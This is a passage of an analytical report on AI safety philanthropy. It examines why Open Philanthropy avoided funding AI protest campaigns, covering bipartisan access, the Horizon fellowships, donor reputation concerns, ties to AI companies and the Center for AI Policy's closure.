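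Bostrom had described a similar problem in 2011. When a subject attracts cranks, serious researchers and their sponsors may avoid it to protect their reputations, so important work may not get done. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Alfour cites Control AI's work in Britain as evidence that plain speaking works. Experts had warned the group that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation. In little more than a year, it briefed over 150 lawmakers on these subjects, and 112 backed its campaign. The group also credits the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026.

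One commenter was unimpressed, counting only 35 of the House of Commons' 650 members among the 112. An online search for five of them turned up just one speech about superintelligence. The head of a French group that does similar work found the result impressive. Signatures are poor evidence that lawmakers will pass a costly law, but they are evidence against the prediction that politicians would refuse to hear the argument. They are also stronger evidence for direct briefings than for mass advocacy, although Control AI uses advertising too.

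### Can anyone manage the debate?

Davidmanheim's essay gives a more general reason to doubt cautious messaging. To shift public debate by saying less than you believe, you would have to predict how different audiences will react, how the media will present your words, and how opponents will respond to those reactions. Each group is also trying to influence the others. He thinks almost nobody can do this, and that people overrate their chances because they remember the few strategies that seemed to work.

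He applies this to effective altruism, the source of much of the concern about AI risk. For years, many members of the movement avoided talking plainly about extinction to build credibility first. Then rapid progress in AI made the subject famous almost overnight, and people outside the movement began to talk about extinction without that preparation. He thinks the careful wording did little to change the public debate but left the movement's public position vaguer than its members' private beliefs.

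He writes that most of the work on credibility seems to have helped, and that people in the movement really did disagree about how large the risk was. He also admits that his own account is a story told with hindsight, which is the kind of reasoning he criticises.

His argument weakens one defence of Open Philanthropy's caution, but it doesn't support funding a campaign. If nobody can predict the effects of a hedged statement, nobody can reliably predict those of a national advertising campaign. His advice is mainly about honesty, and a think tank can follow it as well as a protest group.

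### Muehlhauser's reply

Yudkowsky has suggested that people in effective altruism hedge largely because of what they can say in polite company. Muehlhauser replied that he differed from Yudkowsky mostly in how confident he was. Since 2010, his own reading of the arguments had been that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, "probably everyone dies", or humans lose most of their power. He became less sure when he also considered other people's views and how similar predictions had turned out. He doubted that anyone could be as certain as Yudkowsky about a poorly understood technology arriving in unknown circumstances. He stressed that he was not speaking for Open Philanthropy, which had no single view.

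This explanation is plausible and fits the doubts he had published since 2020. The bluntness of his reply also suggests that he wasn't hiding his beliefs, at least by then. But his reply can't show how social pressure affected his colleagues, or how they chose their words in earlier years.

Confidence also affects what a person can honestly demand. In a discussion of Soares's post, one commenter argued that someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% may believe that a movement to stop AI could make many possible futures worse. The commenter said such a person can't sincerely tell officials that AI development is ridiculous and should stop without specifying what kind of stop they want. Another participant replied that many such people do wish AI development would stop, but outsiders hear them say only that stopping is naive. The first commenter agreed that this was an easy mistake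 to make and admitted sometimes making it.

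## How did the wish to work with both parties affect its grants?

Muehlhauser expected a fairly small number of officials to make many of the most important decisions about AI. In the United States, those officials may serve under either party, and a policy that only one party supports may be short-lived, as President Biden's executive order on AI was. People who want to advise the government for many years therefore need both Republicans and Democrats to trust them.

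A mass campaign could make it harder to work with both parties. Organisers often recruit through existing activist networks, which may lean heavily towards one party. If that party then adopts the campaign's demand, politicians in the other may treat AI safety as their opponents' issue and stop listening to the field's think tanks as well. This could happen even if most of the public comes to support the campaign.

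Open Philanthropy clearly wanted to work with both parties. It is less clear that this was why it avoided funding mass campaigns, because no staff member is known to have said so.

### A field that leans left

The best account of Open Philanthropy's approach is the post Muehlhauser wrote in late 2024 to correct misconceptions about its grants. He did not see reducing AI risk through policy as a liberal or conservative goal. Almost all the US work Open Philanthropy funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan and involved policymakers from both parties.

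But he also thought that most people in AI governance, whether or not Open Philanthropy funded them, were personally left of centre and had more contacts on the left. He therefore considered work with conservative audiences "especially urgent and neglected", and his team regularly recommended such projects to several donors.

*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey that gives his description some independent support. In the survey, 70% of people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, leaned left. It covered the whole movement, though, so the share among AI policy specialists could be different.

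People in a field like this have reason to worry about a campaign that recruits its first volunteers from among their friends. The same concern could also justify a campaign aimed instead at Republican voters or religious groups. Muehlhauser's post doesn't discuss either possibility.

### How the Horizon fellowships work

The clearest example of Open Philanthropy funding access is its support for fellowships that place technology specialists in government offices. It initially ran such a programme itself. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* lists $2,869,940 for that year's group, including grants to the fellows and some of their hosts.

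According to Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, all 15 finalists in the first year found a placement. Applicants for the next round sent a CV, short answers about their motivations and an essay of up to 500 words. They did not need policy experience. In an online Q&A, Open Philanthropy said it was "particularly excited" to support people who shared its focus on the long-term effects of a few technologies, especially AI and biotechnology, and that it would also consider their aptitude for policy work.

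Open Philanthropy later stopped running the programme, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service now offers a very similar one. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* names Open Philanthropy as Horizon's first funder.

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) sets out the terms for fellows who start work in 2027. Horizon selects them through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. From January to March they train part-time in how the federal government works and how to write policy memos, and they finish with a weekend in Washington. In April and May they approach the offices they want to join. Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews, and nearly all fellows find a host.

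| Level | Typical experience | Base salary | First term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under three years of full-time work and no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months, at think tanks only |
| Fellow | At least three years of relevant work, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months |
| Senior fellow | At least 12 years of work, including leadership | $190,000 or more | 12 months |

Horizon also gives each fellow $17,000 in place of benefits and $3,000 for professional development. The host pays nothing but directs all of the fellow's work.

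This offer appeals to busy congressional offices because they get a specialist without having to agree to any policy. For a funder worried about AI, the benefit is slower and less certain. The fellow may give advice that the funder dislikes, but officials will at least have someone nearby who understands the technology. Many fellows also stay in the field, and Horizon says over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government.

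Good Ventures has been a major funder of Horizon. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an entry in a database of tax filings, shows $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024, of which Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, or about 39%. Its true share could be higher, because several other large grants came through donor-advised funds, and the filings don't show whose money that was.

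### Politico's story

In October 2023, Politico published a long article about these fellows and their funders, which Lazzaro (2023) summarised for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was directing Congress's work on AI rules with the help of Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who each had one of the fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was helping to draft a plan for licensing AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

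Politico's sources saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to leading AI companies. Critics feared that its fellows would draw Congress's attention to distant dangers and away from rules that would restrain those companies now. Lazzaro similarly described the programme as Silicon Valley "trying to sway government officials quietly from the inside". She also explained that it was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in government.

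The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, picked up the story and called Open Philanthropy a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organisation that was funding a vast network to influence AI policy. Horizon now selects its own fellows, but Open Philanthropy ran the earlier fellowship itself and favoured applicants who shared its priorities.

The story's details also show how well the access strategy had worked. Rounds and Young are Republicans, so Open Philanthropy's money had helped place specialists with both parties while the Senate was deciding what to do about AI. That success made the programme worth writing about, since a dozen fellows in less prominent offices would probably have attracted much less interest.

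Open Philanthropy had advertised its fellowship publicly and invited questions about it online, so Lazzaro's description of it as using its influence "covertly" is too strong. But the organisation was becoming more guarded, and Levin gave the adversarial environment as the reason. Politico's article is a likely example of what he meant, although he may have had other critics in mind.

Saying less also has drawbacks. One critic, who generally accepts that AI safety groups have to play politics, later wrote that Open Philanthropy had ended up in a "lose-lose" position. In the critic's view, it gave up useful projects to protect its reputation, yet many journalists and policy people still distrusted it, partly because it seemed evasive.

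### Did it refuse to fund conservatives?

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong. In 2024 he wrote that, from what he had heard, Open Philanthropy would not fund "anything that is even slightly right of center in any policy work". He attributed this to Moskovitz, who was active in the Democratic Party and, in Habryka's view, didn't want any association with conservative projects.

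If Habryka was right, Open Philanthropy was undermining its own strategy. Policy groups that depended on its money would have been afraid to work with Republicans, so AI safety would have become a Democratic cause even without protests.

Habryka presented this as speculation, though he was confident about the overall trend. He was also an interested party, since Open Philanthropy no longer funded most of Lightcone's work. Someone replied that the Horizon fellowship seemed to be a clear counterexample, because it deliberately placed people with both parties. The critic who described the "lose-lose" position sided with Habryka and suggested testing any group that calls itself bipartisan by asking what percentage of its staff is Republican.

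Muehlhauser's post on misconceptions mentioned only "several funders", not Good Ventures, when it described conservative projects. When a reader asked whether the omission meant something, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He didn't specify which kinds. He said the boundaries were fuzzy and might change, and were far from the general aversion Habryka had described.

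The two men therefore agreed that Good Ventures had turned away from some conservative work. They disagreed about how much that mattered:

- **Other donors.** Muehlhauser said his team could find money for this work elsewhere. Habryka pointed out that, by Muehlhauser's own account, those donors declined most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations. He estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of all the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser called that figure wrong, including for his own team, and Habryka accepted that it could be much lower for AI policy.
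- **The supply of projects.** Muehlhauser said there were millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, but that years of searching had turned up only a few conservative projects good enough to recommend. Habryka thought his team didn't know most of the people who could do this work, and that Good Ventures' reluctance discouraged them from trying.

Both could be right about the second point. If people believe that the largest donor in their field doesn't want conservative projects, few will start them, and the donor's advisers will find few to recommend.

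Muehlhauser also argued that Good Ventures did fund plenty of work that engaged Republicans, citing the Horizon fellows as an example. This disproves the broadest version of Habryka's claim. But lending a neutral specialist to a Republican senator is different from supporting a conservative organisation that makes its own case for AI rules. By Muehlhauser's account, the field was short of people with conservative contacts, and Good Ventures had ruled out some grants that might have helped.

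Good Ventures' position softened in 2025. It had withdrawn from several areas in 2024, and on October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy updated its announcement of those withdrawals to say that Good Ventures would now consider "a wider range of recommendations in right-of-center AI policy" case by case. Open Philanthropy did not expect this to change much in practice, because it was already working with more donors. Still, the update confirms that the earlier range was narrower than staff would have liked to offer.

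Muehlhauser's team wanted to reach conservatives but could not always use Good Ventures' money to do it. If Open Philanthropy did not fund a campaign group, the reason could likewise be the donor's limits rather than the staff's wishes, although no staff member has said that Good Ventures set such limits on campaigns.

### Attacks from the right, 2025–2026

Within weeks of that update, the organisation became a target for the White House. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks described a network of effective altruist billionaires and named Moskovitz alongside Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been convicted of fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

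The same month, the Washington Examiner, a conservative publication, investigated Horizon. Its article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, focused on export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to China. One fellow had worked for Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones. Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

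Horizon told the Examiner that it did not "take or advance particular policy positions", that its fellows and donors held a wide range of political views, and that host offices decided what fellows worked on. It also denied selecting people for their ideology. The Examiner's reporting partly supports Horizon's account. It found nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and some fellows had published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

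In 2023, Politico's sources had worried that the fellows would protect technology companies from regulation. Sacks and his allies later made nearly the opposite complaint, that the same network was turning the country against those companies. But the Examiner also quoted a government watchdog who repeated the older argument, that the AI industry was putting its own staff into Congress to write the rules. Each side could fit Horizon into its existing suspicions, which suggests that no choice of fellows would have satisfied everyone.

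In a follow-up article, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, the Washington Examiner noted that Open Philanthropy had given $1 million to The Argument, a centre-left magazine, for articles about economic growth and related policies, and that the magazine had since run pieces critical of AI.

The attacks grew broader in 2026. *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the conservative campaign group Bull Moose Project, places Moskovitz and Coefficient Giving at the centre of a network of donors with $5.9 billion spent and another $37.8 billion promised. It also claims that these donors have made more than $611 million in political donations, 99.8% of them to Democrats.

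Careful grantmaking, such as funding bipartisan fellowships, could not remove the weakness this last figure points to, because Coefficient Giving's opponents will also look at what its donors do with the rest of their money. The larger totals are less informative about AI because, by Muehlhauser's account, AI was a minority of the organisation's work, and the organisation had given far more to global health.

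By September 2026, the Pentagon was also attacking effective altruism. Forlini reports that the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to force the military into submission. Forlini describes the attacks as a way to discredit worries about AI before Congress could turn them into law, and reports fears that they would destroy an emerging bipartisan agreement on AI rules.

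These officials attacked the movement without naming Coefficient Giving, but few organisations have closer links to it. Not all the criticism came from Trump's supporters. In October, the left-leaning New Republic published *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), which argued that the movement had given Silicon Valley's elite an excuse for hoarding wealth.

### Did avoiding campaigns protect access?

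Avoiding public campaigns did not keep AI safety out of party politics. If the purpose was to give opponents nothing to attack, it failed. Politico and the Examiner focused their stories on fellowships, perhaps the most discreet form of influence that Open Philanthropy paid for. Sacks accused Moskovitz of manipulating the public, even though very little of Moskovitz's money is known to have gone to public campaigns.

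Horizon seems to have kept its access to Republicans despite losing the argument in the press. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026) advertised a Horizon course whose participants from the previous year had gone on to work at or with the White House's science office and the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank. Horizon was also still recruiting for Congress and federal agencies in the summer of 2026, and listed the Department of War among the employers of its former fellows. These are Horizon's own claims in advertisements, which leave out any office that had stopped dealing with it, but they make it hard to argue that Republicans had cut it off.

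Open Philanthropy may have kept its access to Republicans because it had avoided mass campaigns. A Republican office can more easily defend hiring a specialist in chips or biotechnology if the specialist's funder isn't also paying for demonstrations against the president's AI policy. Advertising grants would also have given Sacks real evidence for his story about a billionaire's plot to change people's minds. The attacks are therefore not evidence that campaigns would have been safer, since campaigns might have made everything worse.

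Relying on experts arguably also made the attacks easier. Forlini observes that effective altruism's members are mostly white, male, young and highly educated, which makes the movement easy to caricature as an out-of-touch elite. A large organisation with members in both parties and many small donors would be harder to caricature this way. Building one would have taken years, and if Moskovitz had paid for it, critics would probably have called its members hired protesters.

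The public seems to have formed its own view of AI. Forlini cites a poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and reports that hostility to AI appears to have grown since the administration began its attacks. Republican politicians who want to limit AI may therefore find support among voters who have never heard of Horizon or Coefficient Giving.

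## Did the donors' reputation or ties to AI companies influence its choices?

Critics have suggested two motives that Open Philanthropy never gave for avoiding AI protest. Some think Good Ventures' founders wanted to protect their reputation. Others think Open Philanthropy's leaders and donors were too close to the AI companies that a campaign would target.

There is good evidence that the donors' worries, including worries about reputation, ended some grants in 2024. The ties to AI companies are also real. But no known public document shows that either the worries or the ties led Open Philanthropy to turn down an AI protest group.

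### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave several areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. By default, it would also stop expanding into new causes. It said its rapid growth had "stretched us too thin", and it wanted to concentrate on work its leaders believed in and had time to engage with. It described the decision as its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and accepted that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good.

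The announcement did not list the areas. People who lost funding, or knew others who had, named farmed insects and shrimp, wild animals, and the possible welfare of AI systems. Habryka added most of Lightcone's work and several programmes connected with the rationalist community, an online movement that promotes better reasoning and helped start the field of AI safety. Nobody in the main discussion named protest or public campaigns on AI.

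The percentages understate the effect on some groups. Habryka said several Open Philanthropy staff told him that a group with any work in an excluded area generally couldn't get money for its other work either. Alexander Berger, who led Open Philanthropy, agreed that staff would lose a "non-trivial" share of their most valuable grants, though he wouldn't call the change huge. So in 2024 Good Ventures ruled out work that staff wanted to support.

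### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz answered questions in the online discussion of the announcement. He has since deleted his account, so his comments now appear anonymously, as Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton explain on the page for their podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025).

In that discussion, Habryka guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna had strong opinions about work that might harm their reputation, or that was "weird" in ways that might harm them otherwise. Moskovitz replied that this was basically right, but that the harm also fell on effective altruism as a whole. For example, he feared research on the welfare of AI systems would make people think AI safety was about "Terminator scenarios". He later withdrew his agreement because he felt readers had taken it to be only about public relations.

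He also said that Good Ventures had once felt as if it had unlimited money, and had wrongly assumed that everything else it needed was unlimited too. Energy, attention and political influence were scarcer, and defending grants used them up. He had also disagreed with the results of past grants too often to rely on Open Philanthropy's judgement. He said he was willing to put up with trouble for causes he firmly believed in, such as his political work, even though he worried about retribution for it. He made the cuts where he had little conviction and expected the most trouble.

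One participant suggested giving an endowment to an independent body, so that critics could not hold Good Ventures responsible for that body's grants. Moskovitz had once proposed this too, but Open Philanthropy's staff had persuaded him that it was naive. As an example of such blame, he cited a 2019 grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney, through unrelated work. Many people in the city blamed Moskovitz for Boudin, although Moskovitz had not voted for him. A public statement explaining this made little difference.

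This example is the most relevant to AI protest. If Good Ventures funded a campaign group and some of its volunteers later blocked a road or harassed an AI company's employees, Moskovitz would expect people to blame him, whatever the grant was for. This is an inference, because he did not mention AI protest in these comments.

### Habryka's claim about reputational risk

Habryka said in the podcast that he thought Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. By his account, a good project's low reputational risk now had to be obvious, because staff did not have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

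If he is right, a campaign group could miss out on a grant without anyone deciding that it was dangerous. Suppose a staff member finds a group whose protests are lawful and well run, but whose name sounds alarming. An hour's conversation might reassure the donors, but if staff can't get that hour, they will probably look for a different grant that needs no explanation. Berger's comments on the withdrawals partly support this account. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for grants that could draw on Good Ventures' limited "bandwidth".

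Habryka was describing the process as an outsider who had lost funding because of it. Van Nostrand and Telleen-Lawton acknowledged that the episode was one-sided, which they and Habryka regretted. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which Van Nostrand and Telleen-Lawton read out at the end.

One reader objected that Moskovitz had repeatedly rejected this account as too simple. Habryka answered that particular misreadings had frustrated Moskovitz, but that he had confirmed the broad outline. Moskovitz's comments partly support both. He accepted that reputation mattered, but he also no longer wanted to find out that his money had given a platform to people he loathed, which could bother someone even if the grant were secret.

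Habryka was sometimes wrong about who could still get money. In 2024 he guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that Redwood Research could not get a grant if it applied again, but Redwood later benefited from Coefficient Giving's growing support for technical research. The limits also changed. By October 2025, Good Ventures was again open to funding work on the welfare of AI systems, one of the areas Moskovitz had worried about most openly.

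Even if Habryka is right about the period after mid-2023, the donors' new caution can't explain why Open Philanthropy had funded research and expert policy work since 2015. It also didn't end grants for public pressure. Good Ventures kept its farm animal budget and made another large grant to The Humane League in January 2025. Moskovitz was evidently willing to accept some controversy for a cause he believed in. A campaign to pause AI might have been harder to defend, because experts disagreed about whether a pause would help.

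### The ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy's closest early tie to an AI company was its $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, which came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky. He held the seat until 2021, according to Fortune (2025). Open Philanthropy made the grant to influence how OpenAI handled safety. One later critic agreed that it wasn't meant to speed up OpenAI's work, but still thought it was a mistake because it had achieved little, helped OpenAI look responsible and encouraged people to work there.

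Open Philanthropy disclosed personal ties when it made the grant. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic, where Daniela is president. Karnofsky, now her husband, went to work there after leaving Open Philanthropy.

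Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, another early investor, said his own policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and he thought Moskovitz's was similar in practice. If so, a rise in Anthropic's value would mainly benefit the causes Moskovitz supports, but his philanthropy would still have a financial interest in the company's success.

| Tie | How it might discourage grants for protest | Reason for doubt |
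|---|---|---|
| OpenAI grant and board seat, 2017–2021 | Protests might annoy a company that Open Philanthropy was trying to influence | Karnofsky left the board before the AI protest groups appeared |
| Karnofsky's marriage | He might trust Anthropic too much | He publicly expressed hope for a moratorium on larger models in 2023 |
| Karnofsky's job at Anthropic | Former colleagues might hesitate to fund its critics | He no longer worked at Open Philanthropy |
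| Moskovitz's investment | A pause could reduce its value | Tallinn also invested, but a fund he pays for considered PauseAI US |

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* includes Coefficient Giving among the organisations that could receive significant sums from Anthropic's staff. If those employees become major clients, Coefficient Giving will have another reason to be careful about funding protests at their workplace. This newer tie can't explain what it did in 2023 or 2024.

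### What critics infer from the ties

Michael Dickens, who writes about effective altruism and where to donate, made the best-known argument that these ties matter. In 2024 he wrote that people could not trust Open Philanthropy to do a good job on AI safety, because it seemed reluctant to do anything to stop the companies he thought were endangering humanity, or to fund people who tried. He pointed to Moskovitz's investment and to friendships between senior people at Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. He agreed with the economist Bryan Caplan that friendship is often a bigger conflict of interest than money.

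A few days later, Dickens said he had thought there was a pretty good chance he was wrong. He had posted anyway because he saw about a 25% chance that the post would be valuable.

He was more confident when he published an account of his own donations that November. He put the chance that Open Philanthropy had bad judgement on AI policy at 80%, and as a rule of thumb he did not want to fund groups that it had funded. But the 80% doesn't measure the chance of a conflict of interest, since people can judge badly without one. When a reader challenged him, he replied that as far as he could tell, Open Philanthropy had not explicitly ruled out any strategy for reducing the risk. He treated its support for a group as weak to moderate evidence against that group, but this hardly affected his choices because he had looked at what each group did.

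He noted that the Center for AI Safety, one of the groups he reviewed, had received $9 million from Open Philanthropy, which doesn't fit his view that the funder avoided anyone who worked against AI companies. The center organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and drafted the original version of SB 1047, which technology companies fought. The grants make a strict ban on funding the companies' opponents less plausible, but they aren't evidence that Open Philanthropy's staff supported the bill, because the money may have been for research and the staff may not have foreseen the bill.

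Supporters of PauseAI US raised a similar concern in a discussion of its fundraising. One wrote that major funders' investments in AI companies "could be a factor" in the lack of money for slowing AI down, and wanted people to sell those investments and support PauseAI instead. Another participant wanted anyone with evidence of such influence to publish it, but knew of none. The discussion was mostly about Tallinn, not Moskovitz.

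Tallinn is a useful comparison because he invested in both Anthropic and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund but leaves its grant decisions to others, partly because of this conflict of interest. By the time of the discussion, PauseAI US had passed an early round of the fund's process. So an investor in Anthropic can set up his giving so that a group that wants to halt Anthropic's work still has a chance of funding. One participant still worried that the people Tallinn had chosen might favour the industry more than they realised.

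The ties could also have influenced Open Philanthropy's choices by making its leaders trust AI companies more, without any thought of profit. Akash believed the leaders had steered many talented people towards testing AI models and designing the companies' voluntary responsible scaling policies, largely because of a bias towards trusting the companies. People who know a company's staff well may find its plans more convincing, and then see less need for protest. Outsiders would find it almost impossible to distinguish this bias from an honest judgement that companies will respond to persuasion.

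Habryka, the leading proponent of the reputation theory, thought Open Philanthropy would probably have been good for the world if Karnofsky had continued to run it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ties to Anthropic were the main problem, because Karnofsky had the closest ties.

### Do grantees criticise AI companies?

In his 2024 post on misconceptions, Muehlhauser replied to the suspicion that Open Philanthropy protected AI companies. "I think frontier AI companies are creating enormous risks to humanity," he wrote. He considered their safety and security precautions inadequate, wanted more protection for whistleblowers, and thought his grantees and their senior employees criticised the companies too rarely. He added that his team had directed money to organisations that regularly proposed rules nearly all the leading AI companies seemed to oppose.

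He did acknowledge that some groups might prefer donors without Open Philanthropy's or Good Ventures' past or present connections to AI companies, and he said his team often recommended projects to other donors. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is a likely example. Habryka wrote that it had mostly tried to avoid Open Philanthropy's money to limit conflicts of interest. In such cases, the group's own caution would explain the missing grant.

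Some readers doubted that grantees often criticised the companies, so Muehlhauser posted about 30 links that a colleague had collected. Most were to social media posts by Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees. The others included a critique of Anthropic's research on the inner workings of AI models, a Future of Life Institute report that graded AI companies on safety, and an open letter on the right to warn the public about AI. Several grantees were among the report's graders, and several had signed the letter.

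Habryka questioned some of the names on the list. Two were writers for Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. Muehlhauser confirmed that Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect and called the writers' inclusion a mistake. Habryka also asked about a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, but that example was sound because Open Philanthropy had funded the organisation in 2022.

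The corrected list shows that some people who took Open Philanthropy's money were free to criticise AI companies publicly. It is weaker evidence for Muehlhauser's original claim that several grantees regularly did so in official communications. Most of the examples were personal posts, and his colleague had picked them because they were easy to find. A donor might also tolerate a researcher's sharply critical post but refuse to pay for a demonstration.

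Habryka thought Open Philanthropy had become fairly relaxed about criticism of OpenAI after its board tried to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, because there was no longer a good relationship to protect. He thought criticising Anthropic was slightly risky, especially for anyone who said that the company was harmful and should stop, but that mixing praise with criticism was safe. The critique of Anthropic's research doesn't test his claim about the riskier kind of criticism, since it did not demand that Anthropic shut down.

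Stop AI and PauseAI both targeted OpenAI, but Open Philanthropy is not known to have funded protests there after 2023. If Habryka is right about OpenAI, the old relationship can't explain this, because by then Open Philanthropy had little access to the company left to lose.

### What evidence would settle the question?

The best test would be a case in which Open Philanthropy refused a strong proposal for a low-risk campaign. The organisers would need a good record, accurate claims, lawful methods and a demand that staff already supported, such as asking a company to publish its safety policy. The refusal would then be hard to attribute to a weak team, the risk of backlash or doubts about the goal.

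Staff's next steps would help identify the real reason. If they liked the campaign and recommended it to another donor, Good Ventures' limits would be the most likely obstacle. Moskovitz said he wanted other donors to take on work he had dropped, and Muehlhauser reported that his team had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors in about a year, some of it to groups Good Ventures had stopped funding. If staff supported a campaign against Google but refused an equally good one against Anthropic, the ties to Anthropic would be a more likely reason. The investigator's written case and any messages from the donors would be even better evidence.

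No such case is publicly known. The closest is Akash's claim that he had seen Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several efforts to explain AI risks plainly to policymakers, though he named none of them. He expected Open Philanthropy to say the people involved were too inexperienced and the possible harm was too great, which would fit both its stated reasons and a concern for reputation. He also thought it had become less inclined over time to block or restrain such efforts.

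Other known refusals are poor tests of why Open Philanthropy avoided funding protest groups, because they involved organizations that did other work. Lightcone, which lost funding because of limits that Good Ventures set, runs a forum and a conference venue. The Center for AI Policy, which Open Philanthropy also declined to fund, lobbied Congress.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none exists. Muehlhauser warned that a refusal reveals nothing about the reason for it, and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. Moskovitz would not discuss specific decisions because he thought more detail would only give critics more to attack. He also accepted, based on what Habryka told him, that his decisions had an unintended chilling effect. Some organisers may therefore have assumed they had no chance and never applied.

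## What does the failure of the Center for AI Policy show about how grants were judged?

The director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) published the email explaining Open Philanthropy's refusal to fund the group, so outsiders can examine the decision in unusual detail. CAIP openly lobbied Congress for strict rules and had begun to organise volunteers, which made it closer to mass advocacy than a think tank would be, though it wasn't a protest group. Its director blamed its closure in 2025 largely on funders' bias towards research. The evidence also fits the simpler explanation that funders had doubts about this particular group.

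### What CAIP did

CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who joined as legislative director and later led the group, described its work in a fundraising appeal in May 2025. CAIP focused on Congress because Congress can overrule even the richest companies and very rarely repeals its own laws. As a 501(c)(4) group, CAIP could lobby without limit.

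The Center for AI Policy published a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2024 and revised it a year later to appeal more to Republicans. The bill would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block the release of any system whose audit it found inadequate. Developers would have been liable for catastrophes that their systems helped cause, and the largest data centres would have had to meet security standards and check who their customers were. The government would also have gained emergency powers to act against a system escaping human control.

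CAIP did not ask for a pause. In Green-Lowe's experience, congressional staff met that idea with "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", while proposing mandatory audits led to further invitations. This somewhat supports Levin's view that radical demands are poorly received in Washington, although Green-Lowe was defending his own strategy. He did want the government to be able to order a pause later, and pointed out that it didn't even have a list of the country's data centres.

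In under two years, CAIP held 20 events and 406 meetings with congressional offices, and appeared in 46 news items. It had ten full-time staff at most and about six on average. By 2025, two lobbyists were covering all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees.

CAIP's grassroots work was small and new. In February 2025, it brought 14 university groups to the Capitol to demonstrate AI risks to congressional staff. It then expanded its network to 25 colleges and planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that autumn, recruiting them partly through national associations of teachers, social workers and firefighters. Green-Lowe had found that congressional offices wanted to know which part of the public a lobbyist represented. He thought strong AI laws would eventually require either a mass movement or a disaster that shocked Congress into acting.

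### How the money ran out

In 2024, several donors gave CAIP six-figure sums after a single half-hour call. Green-Lowe estimated that he needed about 80 hours to recruit a new employee and one hour to raise the money for that person's salary for a year. He hired people as fast as he could find them, and by 2025 CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year, mostly for salaries and health insurance.

CAIP's funding then fell by more than half. Eight funders turned it down: Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and two individuals, the blogger Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang. According to Green-Lowe, some told him that other groups looked more promising or that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, while others had heard from third parties that CAIP was not a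 good use of money. In May 2025 it had about $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of the month, and by June it had ceased operations.

CAIP's trouble with funders may have started before 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund rejected an application from CAIP in March 2024, when Green-Lowe believed CAIP had a good reputation among donors.

### Open Philanthropy's reasons

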